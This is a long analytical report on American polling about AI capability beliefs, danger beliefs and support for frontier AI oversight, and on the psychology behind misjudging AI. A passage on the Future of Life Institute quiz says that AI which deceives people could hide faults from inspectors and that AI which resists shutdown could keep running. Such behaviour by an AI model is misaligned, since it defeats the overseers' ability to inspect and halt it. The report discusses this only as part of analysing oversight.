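# Public disbelief in AI capability and the political feasibility of safety oversight

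## Belief in AI's abilities, fear of its dangers and support for oversight

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models in late 2026. American companies build the strongest of these systems, and governments are still deciding how closely to supervise their development. In a democracy, that decision depends partly on how capable voters and politicians think the systems are, and some think they can do very little.

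American polls suggest that people who think little of AI still see a need to regulate it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 63% of heavy users. Non-users were also more likely to expect AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years (54%, compared with 29% of heavy users).

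For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had a pollster quiz 2,000 American adults on what AI could already do. The quiz is a better test of doubt about AI than whether people use it, since people avoid AI for many reasons. The 15% with the lowest scores still supported slow, heavily regulated development more than any other approach, followed by an immediate pause. But 39% of the same group also supported unrestricted development, which suggests that some of them agreed with most of the approaches they were shown.

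A person can dislike AI, think it useless and want rules for it without contradiction. Someone who finds chatbots unreliable has a good reason to keep them out of hospitals and schools, and a data centre may raise local electricity bills whether or not its output is any good. A writer in The Philosophical Salon, an online magazine, recalls a phase when many people held that language models, the systems behind chatbots, did not work and were by definition useless or harmful. Belshaw, in *Anti-anti-AI sentiment*, reposted an essay whose author notes that people who call AI fake and people who call it dangerous both think it could go very badly. But those who call it fake may want the government to regulate school software and power lines, and not the models that could help somebody build a weapon.

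### Five things that polls blur

Much of the confusion comes from the survey questions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field, drawing partly on a database of about 1,800 questions. It groups the questions by themes that include background beliefs (such as beliefs about what AI can do), general attitudes, risks, and governance. It also warns that people's opinions of AI do not directly predict their political behavior. Discussions of the politics of oversight need separate names for five quantities.

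Capability belief is what a person thinks AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do. The Future of Life Institute's pollster measured it by listing tasks and asking when AI would manage each, on a scale from "Already can" to "Never". The tasks included recommending films, deceiving humans and acting to avoid a shutdown. The pollster scored responses against an answer key, which goes out of date. In September 2025 it treated running a successful company as something AI could not do, and a respondent who thought otherwise lost a point. Gallup (2026) avoids an answer key by asking whether AI does a given task better or worse than people do.

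Danger belief is what a person thinks AI could do to people or society, and how likely they think that is. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm to humanity if companies built it without proper safeguards, and half rated this very likely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, measures worry, and reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Worry can differ from perceived likelihood, because a person may worry a good deal about something they think unlikely if it is bad enough.

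Attitude means liking or disliking AI. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 18% leaned towards excitement about AI's growth and 56% towards concern about its risks. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over half in three years. Even among daily users, 48% are worried about AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

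Support for oversight is the measure that advocates of regulation quote most often. In Annenberg's survey, 68% of adults said the government had done "too little" so far to regulate AI, but they could have been thinking of deepfakes, children's safety, privacy or jobs. AIPI's poll was more specific. It asked whether companies should be required to submit their most advanced models for government testing or be allowed to volunteer them, and 65% of voters chose the requirement while 22% chose the voluntary system.

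AI looks much weaker on salience, which is how much an issue counts when people vote or politicians set priorities. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in contested districts named AI as the issue Congress should make its top priority. Pew Research Center asked voters an open question about which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, and economic issues led by a wide margin (*As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center*, 2026). Just before the November midterms, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' top concerns.

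Many popular poll questions mix these quantities. AIPI asked voters whether they agreed with a statement that more powerful AI brings "a serious risk of losing control" and that Congress should deal with it. The statement combines a belief about danger with a demand for action, so although 84% agreed, a voter who accepts only one of the two cannot answer accurately. Similarly, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view. That group could include people who fear superhuman AI, people who resent a nearby data centre, and people who think companies are releasing shoddy products.

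### From belief to lasting oversight

In one simple theory, people who think AI systems are powerful will see them as dangerous and therefore support oversight. Supporters will come to care enough to vote on it, politicians will respond with a law, and the law will survive when another party takes power. On this theory, disbelief prevents every later step, so advocates should focus on persuading doubters.

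Belief in AI's abilities does not always lead to fear of its dangers or support for oversight. The link between belief and fear looks fairly strong in the Future of Life Institute's data, where 79% of high scorers on the quiz but only 48% of low scorers called possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Yet 52% of respondents who work in AI, and who presumably know what the systems can do, supported unrestricted development. People can also accept that AI is dangerous but oppose oversight, for instance because they fear that domestic rules would let China take the lead.

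The gap between support for regulation and its importance to voters is easier to document. In October 2026 the pollster that found 1% for AI in contested districts published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), in which 66% of Americans, including 61% of Republicans, wanted more regulation. The two samples differ, and Navigator also found that a growing share of people wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though behind inflation and the economy. Even so, a politician who ignored this majority in 2026 probably ran little risk of losing a seat over it.

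Government can act on AI oversight before voters make it a priority. In June, when hardly anyone ranked AI as the top issue, White House officials were considering an executive order to create a formal safety review for the most advanced models, and AIPI was already polling on it. A president can sign such an order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it just as easily. A statute is harder to repeal but also harder to pass, and the frontier AI bills before Congress had not become law by early December 2026. A later Congress can also weaken a statute by underfunding the agency that enforces it. Oversight will last only if it keeps both its powers and its budget after control of government changes.

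The importance of disbelief depends on whether it weakens support for oversight or the priority people give it. If support is broad among both doubters and believers, convincing doubters of AI's abilities adds little support. It might still make them give the issue more weight when voting, since few people will vote on a danger they consider imaginary.

### What oversight means in practice

Oversight of frontier AI means rules and bodies for testing, licensing, inspecting or halting the systems. The mildest form is testing before release, in which government experts try to make a model help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. By mid-2026 the American government was testing major AI companies' models by agreement, and a testing law would make this mandatory. Licensing goes further, because a company may not release a model, or in stricter versions may not train one, until a regulator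 approves. Inspectors work inside the company. They can check whether staff follow the safety plan and whether the model is secure against theft, and they can examine systems that the company uses internally but has never sold. An authority with the power to halt can stop a training run or withdraw a model already in use. This requires both a legal right and a technical means of shutting the model down, and 86% of voters polled by AIPI wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems.

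A government can have one of these powers without the others. In an essay on AI denial discussed below, the historian Rutger Bregman compares the way Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates frontier models to the way the American drug regulator evaluates medicines. The comparison holds for testing, but a drug regulator can also refuse approval. A government that can only test models can do no more than warn about them.

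### What frontier AI can do in December 2026

Describing the public's view of AI as disbelief requires evidence of what AI can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified all of it. The news also reached the general press, where Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) appeared three days after the announcement.

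Performance on ordinary paid work is a less spectacular but probably more useful measure of AI's abilities. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. In software, the research group METR estimates the longest coding task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* puts this at 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. By December models often finished jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

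The same evidence also shows AI's limits. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three in five freelance projects. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk strongly criticizes people who call AI incompetent, but he concedes that a chatbot asked to find a half-remembered quotation will often invent one. Companies have also deployed AI too early. McDonald's dropped a drive-through system that kept adding bacon to ice cream, although that system predated 2026 and used weaker models.

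Beliefs about AI's dangers are harder to check than beliefs about its abilities. Testers can find out whether a model can assist an attack. Bregman reports that the AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that two new models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could discover and exploit critical security flaws. But no test can measure the probability that some future system will escape human control. Someone who denies that current models can help hackers is therefore contradicted by test results, while someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1% disagrees with other people's judgement and may turn out to be right.

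### Disbelief and reasoned doubt

Disbelief here means rating AI's capabilities or dangers well below what tests and incidents show. People often use the word "denial" more loosely, and a writer for Mind Matters (2026), a commentary site on natural and artificial intelligence, objects to this with some justification. The writer argues that rejecting established facts is denialism, but that holding a different view is not proof of a psychological defence. By this standard, the claim that "AI systems never improve" would be denialism. The objection is a good reason to use the label only for claims that can be checked now.

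Forecasts fail that test. Bregman quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who sees a 60% chance that by 2028 AI will build more powerful AI by itself. A reader who puts the chance at 10% disagrees with Clark but isn't denying a fact.

Doubt about company claims is also often sensible, but how long it stays sensible depends on the evidence. On 20 November, a cautious person had good reason to wait before believing Anthropic's mathematician. After the independent check, continuing to wait would have been disbelief. Distrust of companies' motives is separate from doubt about their claims. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, 78% thought companies promote AI to give themselves more power and 71% thought they do it to make scientific and medical advances, so many people held both opinions.

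A person can think AI is a financial bubble, with companies wildly overvalued, and still rate the models highly. Bregman treats the bubble argument as the fallback of deniers whose earlier claims have collapsed, but that seems too broad. In his own example, the railway bubbles of the nineteenth century ruined investors, but the railways kept operating. The argument expresses disbelief in AI's abilities only when it rests on the claim that the products do not work. Bregman's case against that claim is stronger. A widely shared MIT study put the share of corporate AI pilots with no measurable return at 95%. He points out that this figure includes the 80% of companies that never ran a pilot, and that about a quarter of those that did deploy AI succeeded within six months.

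None of this shows why people doubt AI's abilities. Some refuse to look at the evidence, and others have just not looked lately. Bregman suspects that many sceptics tried ChatGPT in 2023, saw it fumble a limerick and gave up on it, forming an opinion of AI that was roughly right at the time.

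## How many people doubt AI's abilities, and who they are

Estimates of how many Americans doubt AI's abilities run from one in twenty to more than half, depending on the question. YouGov (2026), a polling company, asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much AI would affect society, and 5% answered "a little" or "not at all". In the same poll, 52% thought AI was worse at running a business than the people who do it professionally. Someone can expect AI to change society and still think it runs a business worse than a professional does. Only some of these answers amount to disbelief, and identifying which ones do requires checking what each pollster asked.

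### The sixteen-question quiz

The Future of Life Institute's quiz is the most direct measure because it compares people's beliefs about 16 AI abilities with an answer key. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm classed the 24% who got at least 12 answers right as high scorers, the 61% who got 8 to 11 right as moderate, and the 15% who got 7 or fewer right as low.

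Most respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half gave the right answer on whether AI can deceive people, and fewer did on whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. These gaps matter more for oversight than not knowing about translation would, because a system that can deceive people could hide its faults from an inspector, and one that resists shutdown could keep running after the inspector found them.

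The Future of Life Institute commissioned the survey and campaigns on the policies it covered. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), institute staff call support for regulation "overwhelming" and a "clear mandate". The institute's advocacy probably affected the policy questions more than the quiz, although it may explain why the quiz included deception and shutdown.

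A more serious problem is that people can also score badly by overestimating AI. According to the answer key, AI does not have genuine emotions, which most researchers would accept but nobody can test. In YouGov's April poll, 7% of respondents said that some AI systems were already conscious, and people like them would lose a point on the emotions question. The 15% therefore includes some people who overestimate AI as well as people who doubt it.

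The answer key to a quiz about AI can quickly go out of date. In 2023 the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, had a pollster put 20 true-or-false questions to 1,547 American adults, and only 16% reached the pass mark of 12. According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, 79% "incorrectly" believed that AI could write basic software by itself. Three years later that belief is plainly correct, so the quiz is now useful only as a historical record. Even Ng, a leading AI researcher, was unsure how to answer one of its questions, about whether AI reads chest X-rays as well as a radiologist.

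In the 2025 survey, 36% of low scorers were aged 18 to 34, while 47% of high scorers were 55 or over. Among low scorers, 78% had no college degree, compared with 47% of high scorers. Low scorers also had lower incomes, included more Hispanic and Black respondents, and leaned Republican. Some 29% of them had never used an AI tool, and 13% said they knew nothing about AI.

Low scorers do not seem much like the sceptics who write articles calling AI a fraud. When the pollster asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, they named AI company executives and engineers as often as university researchers, which people who think the products are a con would be unlikely to do. 70% of low scorers were also concerned about AI's long-term effects. Many have probably paid little attention to AI, and some may have rushed through the questions, since random answers would probably also produce a low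 score.

People who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert often gave the same opinions as people who scored low on the institute's quiz. Among these self-described experts, 25% thought something would prevent the development of expert-level AI, meaning systems that match skilled humans across many tasks, compared with 26% of low scorers and 8% of high scorers. They were also unusually likely to favor unrestricted development (46%, against 39% of low scorers). The institute did not publish their quiz results, so they may have known what AI can do and not been worried about it. Some may also have exaggerated their expertise.

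Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March, found the opposite pattern for worry. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were "very concerned", compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. How much people say they know is therefore a poor guide to what they think of AI, and their answers to factual questions are a better one.

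### How much would informing the low scorers change?

The survey's figures allow a rough estimate of how much low scorers lower overall public concern. The pollster asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, meaning systems far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Multiplying each group's size by its rate of agreement gives its contribution to the national figure.

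| Quiz score | Share of adults | Call extinction a good reason | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 79% | 18.96 points |
| Moderate | 61% | 65% | 39.65 points |
| Low | 15% | 48% | 7.20 points |
| All | 100% | | 65.81 points |

The total matches the institute's published 66%. If every low scorer learned enough to answer like a moderate scorer, agreement in that group would rise by 17 points. Because the group is only 15% of adults, the national figure would rise by 0.15 × 17, or about 2.6 points. The sample has roughly 300 low scorers, so their 48% agreement rate has a margin of error of nearly six points, and the national gain could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.7 and 3.4 points.

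If everyone answered like a high scorer, the total would rise about 13 points to 79%. Moderate scorers would account for 8.5 of those points and low scorers for 4.7. Most of the room for change is among moderate scorers, who already know a fair amount about AI, because they outnumber low scorers four to one. A campaign aimed only at people who think AI is useless would miss this larger group.

Even these modest gains depend on the assumption that knowing more about AI causes people to worry about extinction, which the survey cannot establish. High scorers are older and better educated, and either trait might affect both their scores and their fears. The published charts don't adjust for age or education. Worry could also raise scores, since people who already worry about AI probably read more about it, and 59% of high scorers said they often thought about its long-term effects. Two of the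 questions, on deception and shutdown, come close to asking about danger, so some of the link between score and worry is built into the quiz.

Low scorers were also less likely to accept arguments in AI's favour. Among high scorers, 91% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. Disbelief in AI's abilities would produce this pattern, since people who think AI can do little would expect neither great benefit nor great harm from it. Inattention would also produce it, if some respondents chose neutral answers to get through the survey. If half the gap between low and moderate scorers came from education and inattention, informing the low scorers would add little more than one point to the national figure. However, a 16-question quiz is a crude measure of knowledge, which tends to make a real effect look smaller than it is.

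### Few people think AI is overhyped

People who call AI overhyped have heard the claims about it and discounted them, whereas a low quiz score can reflect ignorance. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025. It asked respondents whether, from everything they had heard and read, people had made AI a bigger deal than it really is, made it a smaller deal, or described it about right. Only 21% chose "bigger", while 36% chose "smaller" and 36% "about right". Pew did not ask the 5% who had heard nothing about AI. Among those it did ask, the shares were 22%, 38% and 38%, according to the detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2025).

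Eileen Yam, who directs the centre's research on science and society, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that she felt a little saturated with AI headlines and might have expected the public to feel the same. The low figure for "bigger" surprised her less when she considered another result, that nearly three-quarters of adults thought it very important for people to understand what AI is.

People who call AI overhyped are not especially hostile to it. Men were more likely than women to say so, and adults under 30 more likely than those over 65 (26% against 17% in both cases). English-speaking Asian Americans were the most likely of any group (39%), and they were also the ethnic group most willing to let AI help them "a lot" in daily life. Some of these respondents probably use AI often and think that the promises and warnings about it go too far. Education made almost no difference, which is another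 sign that Pew's question and the institute's quiz identify different people.

Quinnipiac's question on pace found even fewer doubters. Asked whether AI was developing faster than they had expected, not as fast, or about as fast, 51% of adults chose "faster", 38% "about as fast" and 8% "not as fast". The answers depend on what people expected, so someone with very high expectations could choose "not as fast" despite substantial progress. But few people who think that AI has stalled would choose "faster", so the poll suggests that most of the public has noticed the progress.

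Doubts about reliability are much more common. In the Quinnipiac poll, 27% said they could "hardly ever" trust information from AI, as did 44% of those who knew hardly anything about AI. A person can have good reason to distrust a chatbot's facts and still accept that it writes excellent code.

### AI compared with professionals

YouGov's April poll asked how capable AI is now "compared to people who do these things professionally", and how capable it would be in a decade. YouGov recruited volunteers and weighted them to match the population, and the margin of error was 3.8 points. Each person rated 15 tasks from a list of 22. The table gives the combined shares for a selection of tasks, where "as good" includes everyone who rated AI equal to or better than professionals. The remainder were not sure.

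| Task | As good now | Worse now | As good in ten years | Worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 19% | 64% | 20% |
| Creating software | 54% | 24% | 55% | 23% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 39% | 47% | 33% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 38% | 49% | 34% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 54% | 42% | 41% |
| Running a business | 29% | 52% | 33% | 44% |
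| Performing surgery | 27% | 48% | 34% | 44% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 58% | 25% | 56% |

On 14 of the 22 tasks, people who thought AI was worse than professionals outnumbered those who thought it was as good. Much of this doubt was reasonable in April 2026. AI does not perform surgery unaided, and whether it makes worse ethical decisions than a professional is partly a matter of values. Even on software, where AI is strongest, the best models at the time often failed at long jobs, so the share of people who rated AI "much worse" than professional programmers (12%) is a better estimate of disbelief than the share who rated it worse to any degree (24%).

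The forecasts are harder to defend. Respondents expected almost no improvement in ten years. On software, 24% thought AI was worse than professionals now, and 23% thought it still would be in ten years. In the previous four years, METR's estimate of the longest coding task that AI can manage had grown from seconds to hours. Anyone who knew that and still expected no further progress would need a reason to think progress was about to stop. Driving was the main area where respondents did expect improvement, perhaps because many people can picture a better self-driving car more easily than a better AI programmer.

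A different wording produced a very different forecast. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, under a definition that included managing corporate strategy and carrying out business plans over several years. Six months later, only a third of YouGov's respondents thought AI would run a business as well as professionals even by 2036. The institute's respondents had just read that Google, OpenAI and other companies were working on such systems, which may have made their arrival seem more likely. Many people probably have no settled forecast and base their answer on the information in the question.

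People's views of AI's abilities also depend on whom it is compared with. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI thinks better or worse than various people, including politicians. Against the average person, 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. Views of AI were more favourable on questions that need factual knowledge (44% better, 18% worse) than on those that need creativity (25% better, 37% worse). Just over half (52%) said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so. That result probably reflects opinions of Trump more than opinions of AI.

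Misunderstanding how chatbots work may also lead people to underrate them. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Of the respondents, 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script. Only 28% knew that it generates words from patterns it has learned, and regular users did no better. Mishra, an education researcher, worries that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots too much. But they also have reason to expect too little of AI, because a database cannot contain a proof that nobody has written yet. Understanding how chatbots work doesn't guarantee a high opinion of AI either, as many people dismiss language models because they "only" predict words.

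AI experts expect much more from AI than the public does. In Pew's surveys, 74% of AI experts and 17% of American adults thought AI was very likely to make people more productive. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the public expected Americans to use generative AI in 10% of their working hours by 2030, far less than experts expected. Experts have reasons other than evidence to be optimistic, including their salaries, so these gaps are only a rough measure of how far the public underrates AI.

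### Doubt is softening slowly

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offers one of the few comparisons over several years. Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 to compare AI with people on a set of tasks. Americans rated AI worse overall on every task both times, but the share who answered "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the movement was to "about the same". The share who answered "better" rose only for help with homework, from 26% to 29%.

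Pew found a similar shift when it asked people whether they would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share who answered "no" fell from 63% to 54%. The share who answered "yes" stayed at 13% while "not sure" rose ten points, so people seem to be growing less certain of their doubts without yet coming to trust AI.

The share of adults concerned that AI could end the human race rose faster, from 37% in March 2025 to 45% in April 2026, according to YouGov. The eight-point rise is probably too large to be sampling error. Part of it may reflect a general souring on AI, since the share who expected AI to affect society badly also grew between the two polls, from 40% to 46%. Concern about the concentration of power in technology companies stayed at 74%, so not every worry about AI grew.

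Attitudes toward AI barely changed in the first half of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error, while the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The survey measured whether people liked AI, not whether they believed in its abilities, but it suggests that impressive new models may not change public opinion within months. YouGov conducted its July poll four months before the Riemann proof, and it is still unknown whether the proof persuaded anyone outside mathematics.

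Evidence from other countries is thinner. Stanford's international comparison covers trust in governments to regulate AI, which was lower in the United States (31%) than in any other country surveyed. People's trust in regulators is not evidence of what they think AI can do. Americans may doubt AI more or less than Germans or Indians do, so the American figures may not apply elsewhere.

### A minority view that crosses party lines

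Only a minority of people disbelieve outright in AI's abilities, on every measure that comes close to capturing this: 5% expect AI to have little or no effect on society, 12% think it is much worse than professional programmers, and 15% scored low on the quiz. Pew found that 21% think AI is overhyped, but that figure probably overstates disbelief because it includes enthusiasts who are tired of the publicity. Uncertainty is at least as common as disbelief. In YouGov's survey, 23% of respondents were not sure how AI compares with professional programmers. Doubt becomes widespread only when pollsters ask about the future or about work that depends on judgement.

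Republicans and Democrats give nearly the same answers to the broadest questions. In Pew's survey, 21% of each party, including those who lean towards it, said people had made AI a bigger deal than it really is. In the Quinnipiac poll, 7% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats thought AI was developing more slowly than they had expected. The institute's survey found that 72% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats expected companies to develop expert-level AI, compared with 84% of independents.

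The parties differ on some abilities. In YouGov's April poll, 46% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought AI was worse than professionals at scientific research, and on software the figures were 32% and 19%. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because only 200 to 270 people from each party answered each question. The gaps fit the dismissive tone of some left-wing writing about AI, but low scorers on the institute's quiz leaned Republican, which points the other way. Republicans were also slightly more doubtful than Democrats about AI's ability to predict the weather and the stock market.

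YouGov found in July that Republicans are also more likely to use AI and to expect it to benefit society. Heavy users rate AI's reasoning more highly than people who rarely or never use it, so Republicans' higher ratings may come partly from experience. They may also come from liking AI or the politicians who promote it.

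## How people judge a technology they cannot test

Few people can check for themselves what a frontier model can do. Old and new models alike can write a decent recipe or cover letter, and hardly anyone can tell whether a long proof is correct. People judge AI by the few answers they have seen, the stories they have heard and how they feel about the technology. These habits account for much of the disbelief, even without the influence of politics or group loyalty.

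### Judging AI as if it were a person

A teacher who sees that a pupil cannot add fractions can infer that the pupil will almost certainly fail at calculus, because most people find the same mathematical problems hard. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people reason about AI in the same way.

Dreyfuss and Raux model every test-taker as having a single level of ability and every task as having a single level of difficulty. Failing an easy task is then stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and passing a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one. This reasoning works well for people, but it goes wrong for AI when someone assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI too. In the model, the difficulty a person expects a task to have for AI is λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for AI),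 where λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the person judges AI's difficulties correctly, and at 1 they assume these are the same as human difficulties.

The researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. Then 911 people estimated how likely ChatGPT was to have solved particular problems, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates ran from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

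Participants next saw ChatGPT's answer to one more problem and revised an earlier estimate. A failure on an easy problem lowered estimates more than a failure on a hard one, by about 5 points out of 100 when calculated from the published coefficients. A success on a hard problem raised them about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Difficulty therefore mattered less for failures than for successes, which is a reason not to attribute too much disbelief to mistakes on easy problems.

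Dreyfuss and Raux found a clearer effect on behaviour with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors that other parents had rated equally useless. Some errors were understandable, as if a parent had asked which car seat to buy and was told where in the car to install it. Others were bizarre, as if the reply had been about baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who saw understandable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre ones. The bizarre errors therefore put people off a chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful.

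### From a miscounted mug to research mathematics

The sort of mistake that misleads people is easy to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models get it wrong.

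Suppose a user who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can do research mathematics puts this question to a chatbot, and it answers three. Reasoning as they would about a person, the user guesses that someone capable of research mathematics would miscount the mugs one time in 50, and someone incapable of it one time in five. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20), so the chance that AI can do research mathematics drops from 50% to 9%. But if counting objects in pictures and doing mathematics are separate skills in AI, and capable and incapable systems miscount equally often, the chance should stay at 50%.

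Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that the skills are largely separate. People did worst on the mathematical and rule-following questions (76% correct) and best on the picture questions (84%), while the models got 98% of the mathematical ones and 83% of the picture ones. Across 19 narrower categories, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (correlation −0.64). Misreading pictures caused 73% of the models' wrong answers.

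The miscounted mug is still good evidence about which chatbot the user has. On a single try, the weakest model in the test failed 31% of the questions and the strongest failed 2%. A user who thought the two equally likely before seeing a mistake should put the odds at about 14 to 1 that they are talking to the weak one. They could fairly conclude that this chatbot is poor, but it would be a mistake to conclude the same about AI in general.

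The questions exaggerate how badly AI does on simple things, because Kelly and colleagues began with AI blunders that had spread on social media and kept only questions that at least one model had failed and where failure would look absurd. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on normaltech.ai, argues that nobody has tested the popular saying that what is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. A set of questions chosen to trip up models can't settle whether that saying is true. The argument about the mugs needs only the weaker claim that a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find easier, and the test results support that claim well.

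### One impression of the whole system

People seem to have some sense of which skills go together when they judge an AI. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa and colleagues found that people drew conclusions about physics from an AI's performance in mathematics, but not about literature.

A later experiment found that people also carry their impressions of an AI assistant between quite different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and participants learned after every answer whether it was right. For every 10 points higher that a participant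 rated the assistant at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over from one task to the next as an error, because performance on one did not predict performance on the other in their study. That standard is too strict for real products, where models that do well at one task usually do well at others and users are reasonable to expect this. But a general impression will still mislead users where a model's abilities are as uneven as they were on Kelly and colleagues' questions.

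Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 30 to 50, they raised it to about 40. These people got feedback on every answer, whereas someone who uses a chatbot at home often never finds out whether it was right. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so a person who revises slowly could still be adjusting to an old model when a new one comes out. The sceptics who Bregman thinks gave up on chatbots in 2023 would have had no first-hand evidence since.

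### Half of adults never use a chatbot

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults never use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Among people aged 65 and older, roughly three-quarters never use them. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Annenberg found far fewer non-users than Pew, probably because it asked about AI in general.

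Many of these people still come across AI, because 60% of adults read the summaries that search engines place above their results. A search engine has to produce these summaries quickly for an enormous number of searches, so its owner probably uses a smaller, cheaper model than it would for difficult work. Companies also tend to reserve their strongest models, or heavy use of them, for paying customers. There are few public figures on how many people see only free versions.

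AI models differ widely in reliability. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions in sets of four similar ones and measured how often a model answered all four correctly four times in a row. The best model did this 92% of the time and the weakest 19%. Someone who uses only a weak model can reasonably call AI unreliable, and may not know that a much better one exists.

Lack of exposure cannot be the whole explanation, however, because about seven in ten of the low scorers on the Future of Life Institute's quiz had used an AI tool. How people use chatbots also matters. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, about four in ten adults used them to search for information, the most common use, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Someone who uses a chatbot to look up opening hours sees no evidence that a similar system can find security flaws in a bank's software.

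### Straight-line forecasts of compound growth

People tend to underestimate compounding growth, adding the same amount each year when they should multiply. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. It matters for judging AI because METR's estimate of the longest coding task that AI can manage rose from 40 minutes in 2024 to 12 hours in early 2026, doubling about every six months.

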